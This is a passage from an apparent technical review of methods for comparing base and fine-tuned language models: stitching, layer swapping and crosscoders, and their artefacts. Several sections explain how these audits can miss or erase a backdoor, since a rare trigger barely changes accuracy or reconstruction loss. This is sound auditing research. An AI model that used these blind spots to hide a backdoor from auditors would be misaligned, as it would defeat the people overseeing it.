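| Clustered noise to ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

Smith and colleagues attribute the failure in the second row mainly to the Stylized network's poor accuracy on its own task. Any failed stitch is hard to interpret, because a good map may exist that training didn't find.

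The digit-free experiments show that a successful stitch is not enough to establish that two networks use the same information. They depart from the original stitching rules, because they train the map on a task the receiver never learned, and they don't show that Bansal and colleagues were wrong about their own networks.

### How the map supplies what the sender lacks

Suppose a colour network gives the activation (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for green. The receiver's later layers classify (4, 0, 1) as a zero and (0, 3, 2) as a one. A matrix W with these two vectors as its rows maps red to the first and green to the second, so the receiver outputs "zero" for red and "one" for green. The link between red and zero came from the labels used in training and is stored in W.

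With ten classes and hundreds of numbers per activation, the classes' average activations are almost always linearly independent, so a linear map can send each average to any target. The sender's activations must form well-separated clusters, but the clusters can be based on anything. When Smith and colleagues doubled the spread of the artificial activations from 0.5 to 1, accuracy with a digit receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked at later layers, even though a network that distinguishes a 7 from an 8 must represent them differently.

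They conclude that the map and the receiver together act as "a complex but fixed probe", a classifier that reads out whichever classes the sender has separated. This description is exact when the stitch is just before the final layer. If the receiver's remaining layer is a matrix C, the stitched network computes hWC, and as long as the columns of C are independent, the map W can be chosen so that WC equals any linear classifier. The 88.4% in the birdsong row therefore measures how well the ImageNet network separates its own classes, and depends very little on birdsong.

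### Direct matching as a middle course

Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, put much of the blame on task-loss training. They checked whether each method could recognise that a layer is most similar to itself, and whether it could pick out the corresponding layer in a network trained from another seed. They tried both on ResNets, which are convolutional image networks, and on small vision transformers:

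| Method | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Corresponding layer, ResNets | Corresponding layer, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct-matching stitching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

A stitching map trained on task loss could even feed the output of a ResNet's eighth and last block back in after its first block without losing accuracy. Detectors trained to recognise activations that a given layer would not normally produce could, in most cases, completely separate the stitched activations from the receiver's own. The map had produced unusual activations that happened to make the receiver give the right answers.

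Direct matching mostly avoids this because it is fitted to the receiver's normal activations. It also did well on a version of Ding and colleagues' test that deletes components from the activations. Across six combinations of network and dataset, its rank correlation with the drop in probe accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. However, Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers, and they didn't test networks that reach the same answers from different cues.

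### Testing compatibility in both directions

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) tested that case in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* and found that direct matching can fail there too. In the deeper layers, it measured high similarity between a normal image classifier and one that relied on a coloured pixel planted in each image. They argue that ordinary stitching checks compatibility only forwards, from the join to the output, and should also check backwards, by testing which inputs the sender treats as the same.

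For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activation at the join is almost the same as for x. They train the map on the new image x′, using the receiver's response to x′ as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary images. Suppose the sender recognises cats by a planted pixel and the receiver by their shape. At a deep layer, x′ needs to contain the pixel but not the shape, so the receiver doesn't respond to it as a cat. A map trained on these responses fails on real cats. If both networks rely on shape, x′ has to preserve the shape, and the map works.

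Correct labels can't serve as the target here, because they don't depend on how the receiver responds to x′. The receiver's output can, and so can its activation at the join, as in direct matching. Athanasiadis and colleagues add an intermediate objective, functional latent alignment, which compares activations at the join and at later layers up to the last one before the output:

minimise the average of Σ cₗ ‖gₗ(hW + b) − h′ₗ‖ / ‖h′ₗ‖

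Here h′ₗ is the receiver's normal activation at layer l, gₗ carries the stitched activation forward to that layer, and the weights cₗ add up to 1. A map that matches the normal activation only at the final layer would still have a large error at the layers before it.

They stitched four senders into one classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network first trained without labels, and the network that relied on planted pixels. In the deep layers, ordinary stitching gave high agreement with the receiver's predictions for all four. With the new test, agreement fell more sharply the more the sender differed, and for the planted-pixel network it quickly dropped to chance. To check the artificial images, they also trained maps on them with correct labels. These maps scored about as well as ordinary ones, so the images had kept the information the sender used.

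In another experiment, they added pixels that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary maps learned to use these pixels under every objective, while the new test greatly reduced the effect, often to almost nothing. The new test also revealed differences between normal networks and those trained to resist adversarial attacks, two kinds that earlier stitching work had found similar.

This fixes much of the problem that Smith and colleagues found, but no single objective was best for every architecture. Some transformers still exploited the planted pixels when the target was the receiver's output, and one large transformer failed to match even itself. All the experiments used image classifiers. The method adjusts pixels gradually, which isn't possible with tokens, so language models would need another way to construct inputs. And because each artificial image imitates an ordinary one,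 the test is unlikely to reveal a difference that depends on a rare trigger.

### Swapping layers without a map

Bansal and colleagues rejected stitching without a map because it fails even when two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. This objection hardly applies to a base model and its fine-tuned version, so researchers can swap their layers directly.

In one informal experiment, researchers progressively replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with the chat model's. With half the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions but kept the base model's directness. When asked who had trained it, the model answered ChatGPT and OpenAI in the early stages, and gave the correct answer, Google, only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. The researchers guessed that the chat layers represented being a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turned this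 into the chatbot found in their training data. This is an anecdote about one pair of models, but it suggests that different layers carry different parts of chat training.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) made a more systematic comparison. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and found that post-training (all the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant) made their answers less accurate on average. For two models with public checkpoints from each training stage, he joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The early layers accounted for most of the change in accuracy. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, post-training improved the answers, and the improvement came from the middle layers. Laubrock also cites evidence that the effects of changes in late layers can depend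 on changes in earlier ones, so a late layer may seem unimportant when swapped in alone.

Direct swapping can also reveal changes that activations at the join don't show. In the earlier refusal example, both models had the activation (3, 4, 0), but the base model's later layers turned it into a score of 0.2 and the fine-tuned model's later layers turned it into 2.2. Joining the base model's early layers to the fine-tuned later layers gives 2.2, and the reverse combination gives 0.2, so the change must lie after the join.

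### What a trained map would absorb

A trained map could hide that change. Suppose a researcher stitches the base model to itself and trains the map on the fine-tuned model's refusals. If the map adds 2.5 times the second number to the first, (3, 4, 0) becomes (13, 4, 0), and the base model's weights give 0.2 × 13 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. The stitched model now refuses like the fine-tuned one, although both halves come from the base model. A first number of 13 may also be far outside the normal range, like the activations Balogh and Jelasity detected.

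Direct matching would avoid this trick, since the activations at the join are already equal, but it can absorb other changes:

| Change made by fine-tuning | What a directly fitted map can do |
|---|---|
| The same shift v added to every activation | Subtract v |
| An old direction made stronger or weaker | Rescale it |
| A new direction, with the fine-tuned model as sender | Give it zero weight |
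| A new direction, with the base model as sender | Build it from existing directions, if they predict it |

In the toy example of a new direction, fine-tuning turned (3, 4, 0) into (3, 4, 2) on a medical request. A stitching map can reproduce this exactly by adding two-thirds of the first number to the third, which leaves an ordinary question at (0, 4, 0) unchanged. An auditor who looks only at the stitching penalty would conclude that nothing had changed. Inspecting the map would help, because W can be the identity and b can be zero when the two models are identical, so any other values need an explanation.

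A linear map can't restore information that the sender has lost. Suppose fine-tuning replaced a weak direction that recorded whether a request was harmful, as in the CKA example, and that information is nowhere else in the activation. With the fine-tuned model as sender, the base model's later layers would then stop refusing correctly. Stitching would reveal this change, which CKA almost misses, provided the test data include harmful requests.

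That condition matters most for backdoors. If one test input in 1,000 contains the trigger, failing on all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, about the variation that Smith and colleagues reported between digit models trained from different seeds. If no input contains the trigger, the backdoor can't affect the score. Direct matching has the same weakness. The rare shift of size 20 in the CKA example would add at most about 0.4 to the mean squared error, for activations with a total variance of about 101.

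The map may even remove the backdoor from the stitched model. Researchers often compute a direct map with the pseudoinverse, which gives zero weight to any direction in which the sender's activations never vary in the training data. If the trigger changes a fine-tuned sender's activations along such a direction, the map removes that change, and the stitched model will behave normally even when given the right trigger. Swapping layers without a map would preserve the change, but the researcher would still have to know the trigger to see the backdoor.

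No published study seems to have tested stitching on a language model with a known backdoor, or checked whether it detects the effects of safety training. Laubrock's models were post-trained, but he examined judgments about authorship and truth, and he knew which behaviour to measure before he swapped any layers.

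## Crosscoders, and the differences they report that are not there

CKA and stitching each give one score for a whole layer, so even a correct score doesn't show what fine-tuning changed. A crosscoder produces a dictionary of latents, some of which appear to belong to only one of the two models, and a researcher can read the texts that activate each latent. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They first used it to follow concepts across the layers of a single model, then applied the same design to a base model and its fine-tuned version.

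### One set of strengths, two reconstructions

A crosscoder takes the activations that the two models compute at the same layer for the same token. From this pair it calculates a single strength for each latent i:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ(base)·h(base) + eᵢ(chat)·h(chat) + cᵢ)

Training sets the vectors eᵢ and the constant cᵢ. The crosscoder then uses the same strengths to rebuild both activations, but with a separate direction for each model. Leaving out a constant vector for each model, the reconstructions are

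base reconstruction = Σ zᵢdᵢ(base)

chat reconstruction = Σ zᵢdᵢ(chat)

In the earlier toy example of a new direction, the base activation on a medical request was (3, 4, 0) and the fine-tuned one was (3, 4, 2). Suppose one latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in both models and fires at strength 5. A second latent has the direction (0, 0, 1) in the fine-tuned model and (0, 0, 0) in the base model, and fires at strength 2. Together they reproduce both activations exactly. The second latent is active for both models, but its base direction is zero, so it adds nothing to the base reconstruction.

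Training minimises the two squared errors plus an L1 penalty:

‖base error‖² + ‖chat error‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

The penalty in the example is λ × (5 × 2 + 2 × 1) = 12λ. It includes the lengths of the directions because the crosscoder, unlike the sparse autoencoder described earlier, doesn't fix them at one. The lengths have to vary because researchers use them to decide which model a latent belongs to.

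To find features specific to one model, Lindsey and colleagues preferred to penalise the sum of the two directions' lengths rather than the length of the single vector formed by joining them, √(‖d(base)‖² + ‖d(chat)‖²). If a latent's chat direction has length 1, adding a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum to 1.1 but the joint length only to 1.005. The sum therefore penalises this small second direction about twenty times as much, and training tends to remove it. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the sum encourages exclusive latents and that the joint length doesn't produce them.

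### The relative decoder norm

The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of a latent's two directions:

R = ½ × (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / the longer of the two lengths)

R is 0 if the chat direction has no length, 0.5 if the lengths are equal, and 1 if the base direction has no length. Minder and colleagues, whose paper also circulated as *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (2025), used these cut-offs:

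| Label | R | Lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | Chat direction at most 20% as long as the base direction |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | Shorter direction at least 80% as long as the longer one |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | Base direction at most 20% as long as the chat direction |

Latents between these ranges get no label.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. A histogram of the relative norms had three clear peaks, at base-only, shared and chat-only. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents. Some of these matched the expected effects of fine-tuning. For example, several base-only latents represented conversations with an assistant that behaved differently from Claude. But Lindsey and colleagues had picked these examples by hand and couldn't readily interpret most of the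 exclusive latents.

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent should have a base direction of zero length, because the latent has nothing to reconstruct in the base model. But a zero length doesn't prove that the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 loss can produce a zero length for a concept that both models have.

### Complete shrinkage

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length b to the base activation, and one latent fires at strength 1 whenever the concept is present. Training has to choose a length u for the latent's base direction. The part of the loss that depends on u is

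(b − u)² + λu

Its slope is λ − 2(b − u), which is zero when u = b − λ/2. Since a length can't be negative, the best choice is

u = max(0, b − λ/2)

The same calculation applies to the chat direction. With λ = 2, training takes 1 off each length, and a concept with a length below 1 in one of the models disappears from that model's side of the dictionary:

| True length, base | True length, chat | R from true lengths | Fitted lengths | R from fitted lengths |
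|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.91 | 0 and 4 | 1 (chat-only) |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.5 and 4 | 0.94 (chat-only) |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0 and 0.5 | 1 (chat-only) |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 4 and 4 | 0.50 (shared) |

The concept in the top row has length 0.9 in the base model and 5 in the chat model, but the crosscoder labels it chat-only and shows no trace of it in the base model. Its true lengths would only just qualify it for that label. The mistake in the third row is worse, because the concept's length in the base model is 60% of its length in the chat model, yet the crosscoder's result looks exactly like a concept that fine-tuning created.

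An L1 penalty also shrinks the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but there it mostly makes a concept look weaker than it is. In a crosscoder, subtracting the same amount from both lengths removes a larger share of the shorter one, which changes their ratio and can change the label. The part of the base activation that the latent no longer reproduces becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

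### Latent decoupling

The second artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones. A shared latent with strength 5 and two directions of length 1 adds λ × 5 × (1 + 1) = 10λ to the loss. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with strength 5 and one direction of length 1, together add λ × [5 × (1 + 0) + 5 × (0 + 1)] = 10λ. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

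A limited dictionary does give a reason, since one shared latent uses one entry and the pair uses two. But this advantage is reversed when the two models use a concept on overlapping sets of inputs. Suppose both models represent "request for medical advice" along the same direction. Both activate it on medical questions, only the chat model activates it on legal questions, and only the base model activates it on health leaflets. The most informative dictionary would have three latents, one for each kind of input. The crosscoder can get the same loss with two:

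| Input | Three latents: number active | Three latents: L1 cost | Two latents: number active | Two latents: L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal question (chat model only) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medical question (both models) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Health leaflet (base model only) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalties are calculated for a strength of 1 and directions of length 1. In the version with two latents, the chat-only latent fires on both medical and legal questions. A researcher would probably conclude that fine-tuning had introduced the idea of a request for medical advice, when it had only extended an existing idea to legal questions.

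Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen something similar in artificial data. They wanted to explain why their comparisons of real models gave almost the same number of exclusive latents on each side, so they generated activations for two imaginary models from a common pool of features and varied how often each feature appeared in both models at once. The crosscoder represented features that seldom appeared in both at once as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two models. Decoupling could therefore explain the balance in the real comparisons, because it produces latents in pairs. The balance would be a surprising coincidence if every exclusive latent stood for something fine-tuning had added or removed. But decoupling can't be the whole explanation, because crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B have learned more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

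### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only latents are artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For a latent j, they keep its strengths and its chat direction, and look for the multiple β that best reproduces some target vector y across many inputs:

minimise over β: Σ ‖βzⱼdⱼ(chat) − y‖²

The solution is

β = Σ zⱼ(dⱼ(chat)·y) / (‖dⱼ(chat)‖² Σ zⱼ²)

If the latent is on or off and its direction has length 1, β is the size of the concept in the target multiplied by the fraction of the time the concept is present when the latent fires. A β near zero means the target hardly contains the concept on those inputs.

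They calculate β for four targets and form two ratios. The error ratio uses each model's reconstruction error, after removing the latent's own contribution from the reconstruction:

error ratio = β for the base error / β for the chat error

Removing that contribution puts the concept back into the chat error. If the base error also contains the concept, the base model has it but the base side of the dictionary doesn't, which indicates complete shrinkage. For the concept with true lengths 0.9 and 1.5, the error ratio is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, which is the proportion that the penalty had hidden.

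The reconstruction ratio uses the two reconstructions as targets:

reconstruction ratio = β for the base reconstruction / β for the chat reconstruction

A high value of this ratio means that other latents already supply the concept to the base reconstruction, a sign of latent decoupling. In the medical example, suppose that 80% of the inputs that activate the chat-only latent are medical questions and 20% are legal ones. The base-only latent supplies the concept to the base reconstruction on the medical questions, so the ratio is 0.8. The error ratio is zero, because nothing is missing from the base reconstruction. An auditor needs both ratios, because the error ratio alone would not reveal the decoupling.

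Even a latent for a new concept usually has a reconstruction ratio somewhat above zero, because its direction overlaps with those of other latents. Minder and colleagues therefore compared the values with those of shared latents. Latent scaling also assumes that the two models use the same coordinates. If the base model stores a concept along a direction perpendicular to the chat model's, β for the base model is zero and the concept looks new. This should be a small problem for a base model and its fine-tuned version, but a large one for unrelated networks.

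### How many latents survived on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, using web pages and chat conversations. It had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The histogram had the same three peaks that Lindsey and colleagues had reported, with 1,437 base-only, 53,569 shared and 3,176 chat-only latents.

Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) had ratios above 0.6, and Minder and colleagues counted these as false. That proportion depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 0.8 on both ratios, 2,970 of the latents would pass, and with a limit of 0.2 only 13 would. So most of the false latents lie between 0.6 and 0.8, where the base model has the concept but more weakly or on fewer inputs. For many of them, the crosscoder probably reported a real difference of degree as a concept found only in the chat model.

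Minder and colleagues also found direct evidence of decoupling. In 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent, the chat-only latent's chat direction and the base-only latent's base direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different inputs, and in the rest they overlapped more. The pairs involve only a small fraction of the chat-only latents, but decoupling can also split a concept among several base latents, which this search wouldn't find.

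The result also appeared in a smaller crosscoder that another group had independently trained on the same layer. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 were chat-only, and 17.7% of these had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, compared with 18% for the larger crosscoder.

### Why BatchTopK removes most of the artefacts

BatchTopK replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed budget. For each latent and input in a batch, the crosscoder calculates

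v = z(‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

For a batch of n inputs and an average budget of k latents per input, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the nk largest values of v and sets all other strengths to zero. One input can therefore use more than k latents if another uses fewer. After training, a fixed threshold on v replaces the comparison across the batch. The loss contains only the reconstruction errors and a small term that brings unused latents back into use.

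This removes the cause of complete shrinkage, because the loss no longer penalizes length. The part of the loss that depends on u is now (b − u)², which is smallest at u = b. A concept of length 0.9 in the base model keeps a base direction of length 0.9, as long as its latent is strong enough to be among those kept.

BatchTopK also gives training a reason to avoid decoupling. On a medical question, the L1 penalty was 2 for both versions of the dictionary. Under BatchTopK, the shared latent counts as one active latent toward the limit, while the two exclusive latents count as two and leave fewer for everything else. The version with three latents is therefore better if the dictionary has room for the extra entry.

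Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by selecting the strongest latents separately for each model, so a shared latent no longer gained an advantage by contributing to both. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling increased, and latent scaling did not confirm more latents as chat-specific. The common budget seems to prevent false differences partly by favouring shared latents, but this may also exclude some real differences.

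With k set to 100 so that the two crosscoders were about equally sparse, the BatchTopK crosscoder found 134 chat-only latents on Gemma 2 2B, and only one of them was false. It also explained slightly more of the variance in the activations, about 88% compared with 84% for L1. The peaks at the two ends of the histogram almost vanished, and the number of base-only latents fell from 1,437 to 5.

A count of latents with both ratios below a given limit shows that BatchTopK also found more latents that really were specific to the chat model:

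| Limit on both ratios | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

The strictest limit gives 301 latents, although only 134 had a relative norm above 0.9. The chat-only label is therefore mostly reliable in a BatchTopK crosscoder, but it leaves out many latents that would pass the ratio limits. A lower cut-off for the relative norm would include more of them, since the relative norm correlated well with both the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87).

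The pattern held for four other pairs of models, including a medical version of Gemma's chat model and a reasoning model trained further by reinforcement learning:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 |
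| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK reduced the number of false latents, but 13 of the 97 it labelled as exclusive on Llama 3.1 8B were still false. The bottom two rows show no false latents because BatchTopK labelled none as exclusive.

Researchers have largely switched from L1 to BatchTopK. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a study of models trained on a teacher's feedback, uses BatchTopK and cites the L1 artefacts as a reason. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which learns one dictionary for several models, gives the same reason and adds that BatchTopK keeps the number of active latents more stable when activations differ in scale.

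### Whether the ranking finds latents that affect behaviour

Latent scaling measures how well a latent fits the activations, which doesn't show whether the latent matters for behaviour. Minder and colleagues therefore used the patching test described earlier, adding to the base activation the difference between the chat and base versions of the selected latents:

patched activation = h(base) + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ(chat) − dᵢ(base))

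For the L1 crosscoder they used the 3,176 chat-only latents, and for BatchTopK the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms. They ranked each set by relative norm and patched in the top and bottom halves separately. If the ranking is informative, the top half should close more of the gap in KL divergence. The test used 512 chat conversations:

| Latents patched in | Gap closed, early tokens | Gap closed, whole response |
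|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, top half | 50% | 18% |
| BatchTopK, bottom half | 6% | 5% |
| L1, top half | 29% | 15% |
| L1, bottom half | 41% | 14% |
| Whole dictionary, either crosscoder | 78% | 59% |

"Early tokens" means the nine tokens after the first one in the response. Ranking latents by relative norm separated influential latents from unimportant ones for BatchTopK, but for L1 the ranking was uninformative over the whole response and misleading over the early tokens. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same L1 latents by the two scaling ratios instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's, so the L1 dictionary did contain latents that mattered, but they could not be identified by relative norm.

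Decoupling may explain part of the L1 result. If a chat-only latent represents a concept that the base activation already contains, patching it in adds the concept a second time, which could make the output less like the chat model's.

However, the comparison is somewhat uneven despite the equal numbers. All the L1 latents had relative norms between 0.9 and 1, so their ranking depended on small differences. Only 134 of the BatchTopK latents were in that range, and the relative norms of the rest extended well below it. Latents in the bottom half probably had more similar base and chat directions, which makes dᵢ(chat) − dᵢ(base) small and leaves less for patching to add. Some of the contrast between 50% and 6% therefore follows from how the test works. The success of latent scaling on the L1 latents is better evidence that the artefacts were responsible, because both rankings in that comparison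 used the same set of latents.

### What false latents cost an auditor

An auditor who checked a random sample of 50 of the 3,176 L1 latents would find about 15 with both ratios below 0.6. Probably none would have both below 0.2, since only 13 of the 3,176 do.

Starting with the highest relative norms wouldn't help. Minder and colleagues describe several L1 latents that they could interpret and that did seem specific to the chat model:

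| The latent fires on | Rank by relative norm | Rank by error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model needs to reinterpret or clarify | 3,143 | 54 |
| Questions about Gemma itself | 2,686 | 62 |
| Questions beyond the model's knowledge or abilities | 2,598 | 36 |
| Broad, conceptual questions | 2,558 | 84 |

An auditor working down the list by relative norm would have to check more than 2,500 other latents before reaching any of these. These latents are selected examples, but they agree with the patching test. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the two latents with the highest relative norms were easy to interpret. One fires when the user says something false, and the other fires when a request leaves out necessary information. Others among the 134 relate to refusals.

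Minder and colleagues conclude that the histogram's clean division into three peaks is a product of the loss. Complete shrinkage moves latents with a short second direction all the way to the end of the scale, so it would produce a gap between the peaks even if the true lengths varied smoothly. The histogram can therefore make concepts appear to divide naturally into old, new and deleted ones after fine-tuning, even if many fall in between.

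Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the three peaks in artificial data that really contained shared and exclusive features. The histogram therefore looks similar whether or not the exclusive features are real, so an auditor can't use its shape to tell. Small shifts in the histogram can also reflect only a difference in the overall size of the activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the chat model's activations have somewhat larger norms overall, which moves the whole distribution towards the chat side.

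One possible control is to train a crosscoder on two identical models, where every reported difference must be false. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which presents a modified BatchTopK crosscoder, describes such a test on two copies of a Llama model, in which the histogram had a single peak. This is reassuring about decoupling, but the test can't detect complete shrinkage, because identical models have every concept at the same length. The penalty would shrink both directions equally, and R would stay at 0.5. A better control would be a pair in which fine-tuning had only strengthened or weakened existing concepts by known amounts.

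Without such a control, each exclusive latent is only a possible difference and needs checking. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends the method to models of different designs, recommends using crosscoders as a first step in finding unexpected behaviours, followed by rigorous tests. Latent scaling is a quick first check, taking only about six hours on one graphics processor for each Gemma crosscoder. It can also find differences that the relative norm misses. On the medical version of Gemma, where BatchTopK labelled no latents as exclusive, 13 latents had both ratios below 0.2 and 55 had both below 0.4.

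## Rare and small changes that a joint dictionary leaves out

Latent scaling can correct a wrong label only on a latent that the crosscoder has learned. If fine-tuning introduced a concept that no latent represents, the change stays in the reconstruction error, and an auditor who inspects the latents won't find it. Crosscoders are prone to miss such concepts because they minimise the sum of the two models' errors with a single dictionary, which favours concepts that both models have.

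### The advantage of shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this by comparing how much a latent adds to the L1 penalty with how much it reduces the error. A shared latent adds twice as much to the penalty as an exclusive latent of the same size, because it has a direction in each model, but it also reduces the error in both models. A concept is worth representing only if the reduction in error exceeds the added penalty, so doubling both doubles the net gain.

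Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens and adds a vector of length s to the activations of m models, where m is 1 or 2. Without a latent, it contributes mps² to the average squared error. With a latent, the penalty shortens each direction by λ/2, as in complete shrinkage. On each token where the concept occurs, each model then has a remaining error of (λ/2)² and a penalty of λ(s − λ/2). Subtracting these gives

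net saving = m × p × (s − λ/2)²

Representing a shared concept therefore reduces the training loss by exactly twice as much as representing an exclusive one of the same size and frequency. This matters only when the dictionary doesn't have room for both. The loss is then lowest if the dictionary represents the concepts that reduce it most, so an exclusive concept must occur twice as often as a shared one of the same size to be included.

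BatchTopK removes the penalty, so the saving becomes mps², which still contains the factor m. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent lowers the loss by 0.6 in each of two models, and an exclusive latent lowers it by 1.0 in one model. The shared latent takes precedence because its total reduction is 1.2, although an auditor would probably prefer the exclusive one.

### How little a rare change saves

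The formula also shows how much frequency matters. Ignoring the penalty, these are the savings for a few concepts:

| Concept | Models | Size | Frequency | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shared concept | 2 | 5 | 1 token in 100 | 0.5 |
| Same concept in one model only | 1 | 5 | 1 in 100 | 0.25 |
| Rare concept from fine-tuning | 1 | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 |
| Rare concept made more frequent | 1 | 20 | 1 in 800 | 0.5 |
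| Rare concept made larger | 1 | 224 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |

The rare concept is four times as large as the shared one, but representing it reduces reconstruction error by 125 times less. The joint dictionary accounts for only a factor of 2, because the concept is exclusive to the fine-tuned model. The remaining factor of 62.5 arises because the concept's rarity outweighs its size, and this factor would also apply to a sparse autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model alone.

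The calculation is the same whatever the concept does, so representing it would save only 0.004 even if it were the trigger of a backdoor. Leaving it out would also barely change the usual measures of quality. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, accepts a crosscoder design if it explains more than 75% of the variance in both models with at most 250 active latents. If each model's activations had a total variance of 100, adding the rare concept would raise the explained share by 0.002 percentage points.

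### Small changes and the limit on active latents

Under BatchTopK, a latent must also rank among the highest on the tokens where its concept occurs. The crosscoder ranks latents by their strength times the summed lengths of their two directions. The rare concept would score 20, and the ordinary shared concept 5 + 5 = 10. If the crosscoder ever learned a latent for the rare concept, that latent would therefore stay active whenever the concept occurred.

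A frequent but small change can be left out because it ranks below shared concepts. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector of length 3, which scores 3. A shared concept of length 2 in each model scores 2 + 2 = 4 and ranks higher, even though the exclusive latent would remove slightly more squared error (9 instead of 8). *Delta-Crosscoder* attributes the poor results of standard crosscoders on narrow fine-tuning to this kind of competition, in which shared latents take the active places because the changes are weak.

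A crosscoder may have no latent for a constant shift that affects every token, because it also adds a constant vector to each model's reconstruction, and the difference between the two vectors can reproduce the shift. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a bias of roughly this kind, so an auditor should compare these vectors as well as the latents.

### Exclusive latents that fire often and mix meanings

If an exclusive latent must reduce error more than a shared one to enter the dictionary, the exclusive latents that appear should fire unusually often. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with versions fine-tuned to be helpful, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text.

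To find out why, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues again used artificial data. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive ones per model and 4,096 learnable latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive ones per model and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often. They conclude that when capacity is limited, an exclusive latent has to carry more information and so represents several concepts at once. Merging concepts this way helps much only if their directions are similar, because one direction can't reproduce several perpendicular ones well.

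The smaller dictionary still had more latents than the 700 features it needed to represent, so the effect can occur without a shortage of latents. Real models are probably much harder to cover, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest sparse autoencoders fall far short of capturing everything a model represents. But the comparison measured how often latents fired, which is only indirect evidence of how many exclusive features the dictionary missed.

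On Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that exclusive latents often fired more than shared ones in both their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. In the L1 crosscoder, how often chat-only latents fired had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the error ratio, which indicates complete shrinkage. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also used an L1 penalty, so artefacts may explain some of the frequent firing and mixed meanings they saw. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation, and its chat-only latents were easy to interpret. Frequent firing therefore seems to be a more general effect than mixed meanings.

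The crosscoder apparently kept the frequent chat concepts and left out many of the others. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat model at the same layer and used latent scaling to pick out the chat-specific latents. These fired about as often as shared ones, and there were many more of them than in the crosscoder. This is evidence against the explanation that the crosscoder's chat-only latents fire often mainly because chat training introduces concepts that are needed often. That may still be part of the reason, since about 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on the markers of the chat template, which appear in every conversation.

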